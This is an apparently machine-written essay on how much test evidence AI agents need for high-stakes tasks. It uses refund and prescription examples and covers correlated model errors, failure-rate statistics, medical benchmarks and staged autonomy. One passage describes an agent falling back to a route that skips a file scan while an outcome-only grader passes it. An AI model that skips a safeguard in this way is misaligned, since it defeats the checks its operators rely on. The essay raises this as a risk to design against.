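Suppose card refunds and bank transfers each fail 1% of the time. If the failures are independent, both methods fail on 1% × 1%, or 0.01%, of refunds. A second method therefore looks very valuable, since only one refund in 10,000 would fail both ways.

A common-cause failure is one fault that makes several methods fail at once. Both refund methods might rely on the same password or on a customer record with the wrong name in it. If a tenth of each method's failures come from shared causes, both methods fail for those reasons on 0.1% of refunds. If the remaining failures, 0.9% for each method, are independent, both methods fail on another 0.0081%. The total is about 0.11%, which is 11 times the first estimate. After the card refund has failed, the bank transfer therefore fails 11% of the time instead of 1%. Adding a third method that shared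 the same causes would still leave about 0.1% of customers unpaid.

Methods can also fail together without sharing a fault, because some cases are harder than others. Suppose all the failures occur in the hardest tenth of refunds, where each method fails 10% of the time, independently of the other. Each method still fails on 1% of all refunds, but both fail on 0.1%, which is ten times the 0.01% expected from multiplying their overall failure rates.

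Software engineers argued about this in the 1980s. Some hoped to make critical systems safer by having separate teams write versions of the same program and choosing each answer by majority vote. Engineers estimating the reliability of such systems often assumed that the versions would fail independently. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities separately wrote 27 versions of a program for a simple missile-defence problem, and Knight and Leveson ran each version on a million test cases.

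Six of the programs never failed, and each of the others passed more than 99% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, and on some tests as many as eight failed. This was far more than would be expected if the programs failed independently, so Knight and Leveson rejected that assumption. The programmers tended to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs, though sometimes the mistakes were different.

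Supporters of the multiversion approach, particularly Algirdas Avižienis's group at UCLA, objected to how the students had developed the programs. They argued that a stricter process, with more careful specifications and better separation between teams, would produce fewer shared faults. Knight and Leveson replied that they had tested only whether failures were independent, and had never claimed that several versions were useless. That reply seems right. The experiment can't establish how often faults would coincide under the stricter process, since that depends on the teams and the problem. It does show that keeping teams apart isn't enough to justify multiplying their failure rates, though voting among three versions can be worthwhile even when their failures are correlated.

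Language models give more reason for caution, because they learn from much of the same text. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. Correlations between pairs of models ranged from 0.74 to 0.82 and averaged 0.77. They stayed about the same after the researchers removed questions whose answers might have been in the training data.

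If three models make equally large forecasting errors with a pairwise correlation of r, averaging their forecasts multiplies the variance of the error by (1 + 2r)/3. Averaging removes two thirds of the variance if the errors are independent, but only 15% if their correlation is 0.77, which makes the three models equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones.

Some of this correlation doesn't come from the models, though. If an unlikely event happens, every sensible forecaster will have given it too low a probability, so they will all err in the same direction. The study's figures for people, typically correlations of 0.1 to 0.3, come from earlier research, so they aren't directly comparable with its figures for models. Forecasting the news is also very different from paying a refund, where a correct answer is available from the start.

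*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) avoids the problem of unpredictable events by using multiple-choice questions with known answers. It measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. With four options, models that picked their wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. The study found that models' errors were substantially correlated, and more so between more accurate models. This is a problem for a business that wants to use two of the best models to check each other, because comparing their answers won't reveal an error they share.

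Using the same model twice is probably worse. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model often failed together, and advise against multiplying the reliabilities of components without evidence that they are independent. A single agent with two refund methods has this problem too, because if it misreads the amount the customer is owed, it will send the wrong amount whether it pays by card or by bank transfer.

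A blocked-method test can easily miss these shared causes, because the evaluator makes the usual method fail in otherwise ordinary cases. The evaluator can get a better estimate by collecting cases in which the card refund failed without intervention and trying the bank transfer on those. The evaluator can also create faults that affect both methods, such as an expired password or an outage at the payment company. The more harm a failure would do, the lower the combined failure rate has to be, and the more cases it takes to show that it is low enough.

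### More methods, more ways to go wrong

A reasonable objection is that a second method might make the agent less safe. Each extra method could be misused, and one may be a false method that the agent only believes will work. Having more options can also hurt performance in itself. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed fewer tasks when Nandi and colleagues added distractor tools, although those tools weren't real alternatives.

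Switching methods also has its own risks. Suppose 100 of a shop's 10,000 card refunds time out, but half of those 100 payments have gone through. An agent that switches to a bank transfer after every timeout will pay 50 customers twice. An agent with no fallback will leave the other 50 unpaid, but the shop will find out when they complain.

A fallback may also leave out a safeguard. *The Detour Is the Danger* (2026) gives the example of an agent that has to scan a file and verify its authorisation before uploading it. If the scanner is down, the agent might use another scanner or call an upload tool directly. The file gets uploaded either way, so a grader that checks only for the file will pass both.

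Wang's logic has an extension for this, in which Kh(ψ, χ, φ) means that the agent knows how to achieve φ, given ψ, while maintaining χ. One of his examples is knowing how to become rich without breaking the law. For refunds, χ could be that no payment goes out before the identity check and that no order receives more than one payment. The grader has to check χ throughout the run, not only at the end. A method that violates χ shouldn't count as a fallback.

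Sometimes it is better to improve the usual method. If the card refund fails 1% of the time and the fallback works safely in half the blocked runs, adding the fallback reduces failures to 0.5% at best. Making the card tool fail half as often would do the same, with no new method to test. The 2025 airway guidelines similarly put more weight on maximising the chance of success than on managing failure, but they keep Plans B, C and D. Agents also still need other methods for some failures, because no improvement to the "restore" tool will recover a database from a corrupt backup.

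The objection is therefore a good reason to restrict fallback methods, but not to remove them where a failure would be serious. The scaffold can enforce some of these restrictions. For example, the shop could lock the bank-transfer tool until a card refund has failed, the payment record shows that no money has moved, and the customer has passed the identity check.

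## How much evidence a high-stakes task requires

Suppose a clinic wants an agent to handle patients' requests for repeat prescriptions. The agent reads the patient's record, checks that the drug is still suitable, and either sends a prescription to the pharmacy or passes the request to a doctor. The clinic gets 10,000 requests a year. The clinic needs to decide which failures it wants to rule out before it decides how many tests the agent should pass.

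### Setting a rate for each failure

The clinic can list the ways the agent could fail, then rate how much harm each failure would do and whether anyone could undo it. The entries below are invented.

| Failure | Likely harm | Can someone undo it? | Highest acceptable rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delays a routine prescription by a day | Inconvenience | Yes | 1 in 20 |
| Renews a drug although a blood test is overdue | Organ damage over several months | Usually, if someone notices | 1 in 1,000 |
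| Prescribes a drug to which the patient has a severe allergy | Possibly death | Only before the patient takes it | 1 in 100,000 |

The list should include failures to act. A day's delay is an inconvenience with most drugs but can be dangerous with insulin, so the first row needs to be split into two.

To choose an acceptable failure rate, the clinic can work out how many failures a given rate would mean. At 10,000 requests a year, a rate of 1 in 100,000 means an average of one dangerous prescription every ten years. But if 1,000 similar clinics use the same agent, the same rate means 100 a year across all of them, so the developer needs a stricter target than any one clinic would set. Aviation targets are very strict for the same reason. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) gives the example of a critical aircraft system that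 fails once in a billion hours. In a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years, there is still about a 10% chance of at least one such failure.

The clinic should also find out how often its staff make the same mistakes. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of robotic surgery, where a moderately dependable robot might reduce the risk because human surgeons fail fairly often.

### How an average hides the worst failures

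Suppose the clinic is choosing between two agents. It estimates that a delay costs $20 and a dangerous prescription costs $500,000.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 95% | 99% |
| Delayed | 5% | 0.9% |
| Dangerous prescription | 0% | 0.1% |
| Expected loss per request | $1.00 | $500.18 |

Agent B has the better average score but would write about ten dangerous prescriptions a year. A test of 200 requests probably wouldn't reveal this, because there is an 82% chance that none of B's answers would be dangerous.

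Severity-weighted scoring is meant to solve this problem by giving serious failures more weight, but the weights that benchmarks use may be far too small for a particular decision. Rabanser and colleagues give low-, medium- and high-severity violations weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 1. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025), a study of AI medical advice, weights mild, moderate and severe errors in the ratio 1:8:24. If a delay is mild and a dangerous prescription is severe, B scores better under both schemes. A scores better only if one dangerous prescription counts for more than 41 delays, and by the clinic's own estimates it should count for 25,000.

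Wu and colleagues chose their weights because small changes to them barely affected the ranking of models. That is a sensible reason for a benchmark, but it doesn't show that a severe error does 24 times as much harm as a mild one. The clinic should therefore look at the rate of each kind of failure, and use a weighted total only if it has set the weights itself.

### What a series of successes supports

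If an agent fails a share p of requests at random, its chance of getting through n independent runs without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The usual 95% upper limit on p is the failure rate at which that chance drops to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

| Failure rate to rule out | Runs needed without a failure |
|---|---|
| 1% | 300 |
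| 0.1% | 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 |
| 0.001% | 300,000 |

The clinic would therefore need 300,000 clean runs to support its limit for allergies. Checking even 30,000 by hand would take one person about 5,500 hours at eleven minutes a run, the pace of the experts who audited the tool-use benchmarks.

The 95% means that an agent that fails 1% of the time would pass 300 runs in a row only 5% of the time, not that an agent that passes has a 95% chance of being good enough. If a developer tests twenty agents that each fail 1% of the time, at least one will probably pass.

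A single failure raises the limit to about 4.7/n. One failure in 300 runs therefore gives a limit of 1.6%, and the clinic would need about 474 runs with only one failure to support a limit of 1%. If the developer repairs the agent after the failure, the count should start again, because the repair may have introduced a new fault.

A test that allows no failures also rejects many good agents. An agent with a true failure rate of 0.5%, half the limit, would pass all 300 runs only 22% of the time. An agent would need a failure rate of about 0.017% to have a 95% chance of passing. An evaluator can avoid rejecting as many good agents by planning a larger test that allows a few failures.

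Littlewood and Strigini prefer to calculate the probability of future success directly. For an observer who starts with no view about a system's reliability, they show that

chance of no failure in the next t hours = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

where t₀ is the number of hours it has already run without failing. After any period without a failure, there is an even chance that the system will get through another period of the same length. The same formula works approximately for runs. After 300 clean runs, it gives the prescription agent only a 3% chance of getting through the next 10,000 requests without a failure. The clinic shouldn't take this figure too literally, because it usually knows something about the agent before testing it. But it is a useful warning against treating 300 successes as proof that the agent is safe for a year.

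### What breaks the calculation

The 3/n limit applies only to the kind of request in the test. If the test records always list allergies in the proper field, the result is weak evidence of how the agent would handle a patient whose allergy appears only in a scanned letter. Littlewood and Strigini note that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another. A clinic therefore can't assume that a result from a clinic with different record software applies to its own.

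Runs also have to be independent. Suppose the evaluator gets 300 runs by testing 30 patient records ten times each. If the correlation between runs on the same record is ρ, then m runs on it are worth about

m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent runs. With a correlation of 0.5, ten runs are worth 1.8, so the whole test is worth about 55 independent runs. If all 300 succeed, the upper limit is 5.5%, not 1%.

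If the grader catches only a share s of failures, the limit rises to 3/(sn). For example, if it catches 60% of dangerous prescriptions, a limit of 1% becomes 1.7%. Evaluators should measure s separately on prescriptions known to be dangerous, because a grader good at spotting delays may still miss a subtle drug interaction.

All of this evidence applies to one version of the agent. If the developer changes the model, rerunning 300 of the original 30,000 cases can only support a limit of 1% for the new version, unless there is a good reason to think the change couldn't have affected the other cases. The clinic should ask the supplier to keep the version fixed and announce updates in advance.

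### What medical evaluations have measured

NOHARM, the benchmark by Wu and colleagues, uses 100 cases based on questions that doctors at Stanford sent to specialists, with details altered to protect patients' privacy. The researchers listed the actions a doctor might plausibly take in each case, 4,249 across all cases, and three physicians rated each one from 1 to 9. Leaving out an action rated 7 or more counts as an error of omission, while recommending one rated 3 or less counts as an error of commission. An error is severe only if all three physicians gave the most extreme rating.

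In one case, a woman with advanced melanoma has had a severe reaction to a cancer drug infusion and wants to continue the treatment. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling the next dose and urgently referring her to an allergy specialist. Gemini 2.5 Pro suggested going ahead with a slower infusion and medicines to prevent a reaction. NOHARM's grader found no errors in the first answer and rated the second weaker.

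The main results cover 20 language models and four clinical tools that look up medical sources before they answer. Depending on the system, the advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, and the clinical tools had the lowest rates. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. Wu and colleagues also scored a policy of doing nothing, which could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases but would have received a perfect score on a test that counted only harmful actions.

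Some of the omissions may be less serious than they seem. The automatic grader was strict and often counted an action as missing if the answer only implied it. Many omissions involved counselling or follow-up, which a doctor might arrange without being advised to. Still, the grader's judgments matched physicians' judgments about as closely as physicians' matched one another's (kappa 0.80 versus 0.78), so it doesn't seem to be badly wrong. Wu and colleagues also warn against treating the harm rates as estimates of harm in real clinics.

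For each case in NOHARM, specialists chose ten changes that shouldn't affect the right advice, such as an extra item in the patient's medical history. With the originals, this makes 1,100 test items. All the models did worse on the changed versions. The correlation between results on versions of the same case was 0.5 to 0.85, so the 1,100 items provide only about as much evidence as 116 to 183 independent cases. Even if a model made no severe errors, the upper limit on its severe error rate would be roughly 1.6% to 2.6%. NOHARM can find dangerous advice and compare models, but it is far too small to show that a model is safe enough to act alone.

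Wu and colleagues also plot each model's worst score across the versions of a case, which makes sense when one bad answer could seriously harm a patient. Like pass^k, this measure shows whether any attempt failed, but it also shows how severe the worst failure was. Worst-case scores tend to get worse with more attempts, so they are comparable only when the number of attempts is the same. For example, an agent that makes a severe error in 3% of independent answers has a 26% chance of making at least one in ten answers.

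*IatroBench* (2026) shows how averaging repeated answers can hide whether a model ever gave a severely harmful one, which a clinic would want to know. It rates harm from omission on a scale from 0 to 4 for six models in 60 scenarios, using five repetitions in 18 of them and usually one answer in the rest. In one scenario with repetitions, DeepSeek averaged 0.8. That average could come from four answers that scored 1 and one that scored 0, or from four that scored 0 and one that scored 4, the worst possible score.

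An average across scenarios can hide just as much. GPT-5.2 scored 0 in several of *IatroBench*'s scenarios but 4, the maximum, in one about reducing the harm from a risky activity, where the other five models scored 1 or 2. It also gave no answer in seven scenarios, which the table leaves blank. Excluding those blanks from an average may leave out the most complete omissions.

Experts don't always agree on what counts as harm. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (2026), three experts rated AI responses about mental health. Only about 27% of the variation in their ratings reflected real differences between responses, and the rest came from disagreement and measurement error. They disagreed most on the highest-stakes items, apparently because they followed different clinical approaches. Averaging their ratings wouldn't settle which approach the agent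 should follow. NOHARM's physicians agreed much more closely, perhaps because they judged specific actions such as ordering a test.

Comparing AI models can help a hospital decide which system to buy, but the better of two answers may still be unsafe. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), 149 doctors judged pairs of answers to 620 real clinical questions without knowing which systems had written them. Two doctors judging the same pair agreed about three quarters of the time.

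### What other industries require

The failure targets in safety-critical industries are much lower than any rate these benchmarks could support. The last column below applies the 3/n rule to each target.

| Setting | Target | Evidence needed from testing alone |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft, catastrophic failure | Below 1 in a billion per hour | 3 billion hours without a failure |
| IEC 61508 level 4, operating continuously | 1 in a billion to 1 in 100 million per hour | At least 300 million hours |
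| IEC 61508 level 4, acting only when needed | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 per use | At least 30,000 uses |
| IEC 61508 level 1, acting only when needed | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 per use | At least 30 uses |

IEC 61508 is an international standard for electronic safety systems, and level 4 is its strictest level. Its limits apply to dangerous failures of a whole safety function, such as shutting down a reactor, and depend on whether the system works continuously or only when something goes wrong. Summaries often omit this distinction. Rabanser and colleagues, for example, give the level 4 limit as less than 1 in 100,000, which is ten times stricter than the standard's limit for systems that act only when needed. The prescription agent acts once per request, so failure rates per use are the better comparison.

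The existence of these targets doesn't mean that testing has shown the software meets them. According to Littlewood and Strigini, the American aviation target excluded software faults. The certification guidance of the time instead set requirements for development practices and documentation, on the grounds that no available method could estimate the probability of such faults with enough confidence. IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing, most strongly at level 4, but *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that the standard also acknowledges how hard it is to demonstrate very high reliability this way.

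Draft guidance from Britain's nuclear regulator in 1991, by contrast, didn't allow anyone to assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 uses, however good the software seemed. If a plant needed a lower failure rate, the remaining reduction had to come from separate safety equipment.

### Why testing runs out

Two papers from 1993 explain why more testing can't provide enough evidence. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli consider a flight system that may fail only once in a billion ten-hour flights. It would run for an average of ten billion hours, or about 1.1 million years, before its first failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce the average wait to 114 years.

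Engineers hoped to avoid this by repairing faults and using the trend to predict the final version's reliability. But the faults that cause failures most often appear first, and the rest take longer and longer to find. In data that Littlewood and Strigini analysed from a military-style command and control system, the total testing time after 40 failures was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure, and after 130 failures it was 70 times. They also cite a study of large software systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of use.

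Butler and Finelli also considered building several versions of a program and having them vote. But they argue that showing the versions rarely fail together takes as much testing as showing that a single system rarely fails.

Systems that act rarely and are quick to test are an exception. If a system makes one decision a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli calculate that testing it to the same standard would take 16 days. That is about 14 million tests. An AI agent that takes a minute per run would need 26 years, although 1,000 copies could finish in about ten days. Writing 14 million realistic cases and checking the answers would be harder. Butler and Finelli noted in 1993 that checking an answer often takes longer than producing it.

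Ashmore (2014) is more optimistic, arguing in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can measure software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. This is consistent with the earlier papers, which accept that testing can establish modest reliability. A clinic can reasonably test for a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, but for 1 in 100,000 it will almost certainly need other kinds of evidence too.

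### Simulating the dangerous cases

The clinic can test dangerous cases more efficiently by creating them on purpose. Suppose 1 request in 500 comes from a patient with a severe allergy to the requested drug or a related one. To keep dangerous prescriptions below 1 in 100,000 requests, the agent must fail on fewer than 1 in 200 of these patients. To support that rate, the clinic would need 600 runs without a failure on allergy cases, compared with 300,000 on random requests.

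This works only if the 1 in 500 figure is right and the simulated records resemble the real ones. It also can't reveal dangers that nobody thought to simulate. The clinic should therefore collect its own past near misses and vary the conditions as well as the records, for example by simulating a day when the allergy database is down.

Passing a test that is harder than the real task is weaker evidence for an agent than for a bridge. A bridge that can hold 50 tonnes can also hold 20. Littlewood and Strigini point out that software lacks this continuity, because it tends to fail on unusual combinations of events rather than under heavier loads. An agent that handles a case with six interacting drugs correctly may still fail on a case with two.

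### Evidence from earlier products

A developer may argue that a new agent is safe because its previous agents have all been safe. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if n earlier products all met their target and the observer starts with no other information, the chance that the next one will too is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After five successes, that is 6/7, which leaves a 14% chance that the new agent won't meet the target.

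Even this is optimistic, because it treats the new agent as the same kind of product as the earlier ones. Nobody has a good measure of how similar two software products are, and a new model can differ from the last one in ways its developer doesn't understand. The developer also needs long records of the earlier agents' use to know that they met the target.

A good record and a successful test are better evidence together than either is alone, but they don't justify very high confidence. In Littlewood and Strigini's example, an evaluator wants to show that a system has an even chance of running for a million hours without failing, but can test it for only a thousand hours. A successful test can support that conclusion only if the evaluator believed roughly the same thing before the test began.

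### Letting the agent do more in stages

Real requests are more representative than invented ones, so the clinic can gather evidence while a doctor still makes the decisions:

1. The doctor handles each request without seeing the agent's answer, and someone compares the two afterwards.
2. The agent proposes an answer, and the doctor approves or changes it before anything is sent.
3. The agent acts alone on low-risk requests, and a doctor reviews a random sample as well as every unusual case.
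4. The agent acts alone on more kinds of request as the evidence for each one builds up.

One clinic would take three years to collect 30,000 requests, but 100 similar clinics could do it in eleven days. The first stage is especially informative because the agent can't influence the doctor. But the agent's answers have no consequences at this stage, so the comparison won't show how the agent would respond if a pharmacy rejected its prescription.

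In the second stage, safety depends on the doctor noticing mistakes. If an agent is wrong 1% of the time and doctors catch 90% of its errors, 0.1% of requests will still go wrong. Doctors may catch a smaller share as the agent improves, because they come to expect it to be right. Omissions are particularly hard to notice because, as Wu and colleagues point out, an incomplete answer from a trusted system looks just like a complete one.

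A randomised study shows that doctors may not make full use of an AI system's advice. In the study, 101 generalist physicians each wrote management plans for six cases, two with only conventional resources, two with access to GPT-5.4, and two with any resources they liked. Their plans scored modestly higher when they had access to AI. When they consulted GPT-5.4, they sent it fewer than two messages per case on average and often left out its good recommendations. Adding all of its recommendations to their own plans would have produced better scores than either the physicians' plans or GPT-5.4's advice alone.

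This is the study's strongest evidence that human review can waste an agent's knowledge, but it doesn't measure how well doctors catch dangerous advice. The study also used written cases, so it can't show whether patients would have been healthier.

Doctors go through similar stages. They pass written exams, then spend years treating patients under supervision while senior doctors gradually let them do more alone. Nobody requires a new doctor to complete 30,000 prescriptions without a mistake, partly because supervisors know roughly how people go wrong and can usually expect a competent doctor to recognise an unfamiliar problem and ask for help. An agent may do neither, so its evaluator has to test for both. A fault in an agent can also affect patients at every clinic that uses it, rather than just one doctor's patients.

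Some regulation depends on this kind of human review. In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts certain software that advises clinicians from regulation as a medical device if, among other conditions, the clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations. A prescription agent in the second stage might qualify, but one that sends prescriptions by itself would have no clinician reviewing them. Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability requirements should rise with autonomy, because an agent that succeeds 90% of the time may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable when acting alone.

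### Watching it in use

Monitoring can reveal changes in the requests and failures that the tests missed. To calculate a failure rate, the clinic needs to record how many requests the agent handled and how many went wrong. Pan and colleagues also recommend measuring how many serious errors the monitoring misses, how long it takes to detect and contain a problem, and how often it stops unsafe actions before they have any effect.

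Failures in use often cluster, which can make a trend look more certain than it is. Pan and colleagues analysed how often Waymo's self-driving cars left autonomous mode on public roads between 2017 and 2019. In a standard model, the rate per mile appeared to be falling slightly. Once they allowed for months with unusually many or few events, they could no longer distinguish the trend from no change.

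Monitoring is most useful for harm that someone can still undo. It can reveal that the agent is ignoring overdue blood tests before many patients suffer organ damage, but it may not show that the agent prescribed a drug the patient is allergic to until the patient has reacted. For that kind of failure, the check has to happen before the prescription goes out, in a part of the system the agent can't change.

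### Putting the argument in writing

A safety argument, or safety case, is a written explanation of why a system is safe enough for a particular use. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) recommends starting with an explicit claim, because no system can be dependable in every respect and under all conditions. The clinic might claim that when version 3 of the agent handles adults' repeat prescriptions in this record system, fewer than 1 in 100,000 requests lead it to send a patient a drug to which they have a recorded severe allergy. The argument should connect each part of the claim to evidence and list the changes that would make that evidence out of date.

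Writing the argument down makes its assumptions easier to challenge, though it doesn't make the evidence stronger. In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (2011), Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues expect expert judgement to remain important because safety claims are rarely certain. The experts should therefore say how confident they are in each assumption.

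Littlewood and Strigini describe how to use such estimates cautiously, by assuming that the system fails whenever an assumption behind them is false. Suppose the agent meets the target of 1 in 100,000 if the clinic's simulated allergy cases are realistic, and the clinic is 99% sure they are. The probability of a dangerous prescription could then be as high as 1 in 100, almost entirely because of the 1% doubt. If the clinic can show that the agent would fail at most 1 in 1,000 times even if the cases are unrealistic, the figure drops to about 1 in 50,000, which is still twice the target. Reducing the doubt about the cases would then help more than running the same simulation another 100,000 times.

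The clinic can also reduce the evidence it needs about the agent by changing the job. For example, the record system could block any drug that matches a recorded allergy, and the agent could refer a patient to a doctor whenever an allergy is mentioned only in a letter. If the block stops 99 in 100 of the agent's dangerous prescriptions, the agent can fail up to 1 in 1,000 times and still meet the overall target. About 3,000 runs without a failure would support that rate. The clinic would have to measure the block's success rate on the agent's actual mistakes, because a missing allergy record could cause both the agent and the block to fail.
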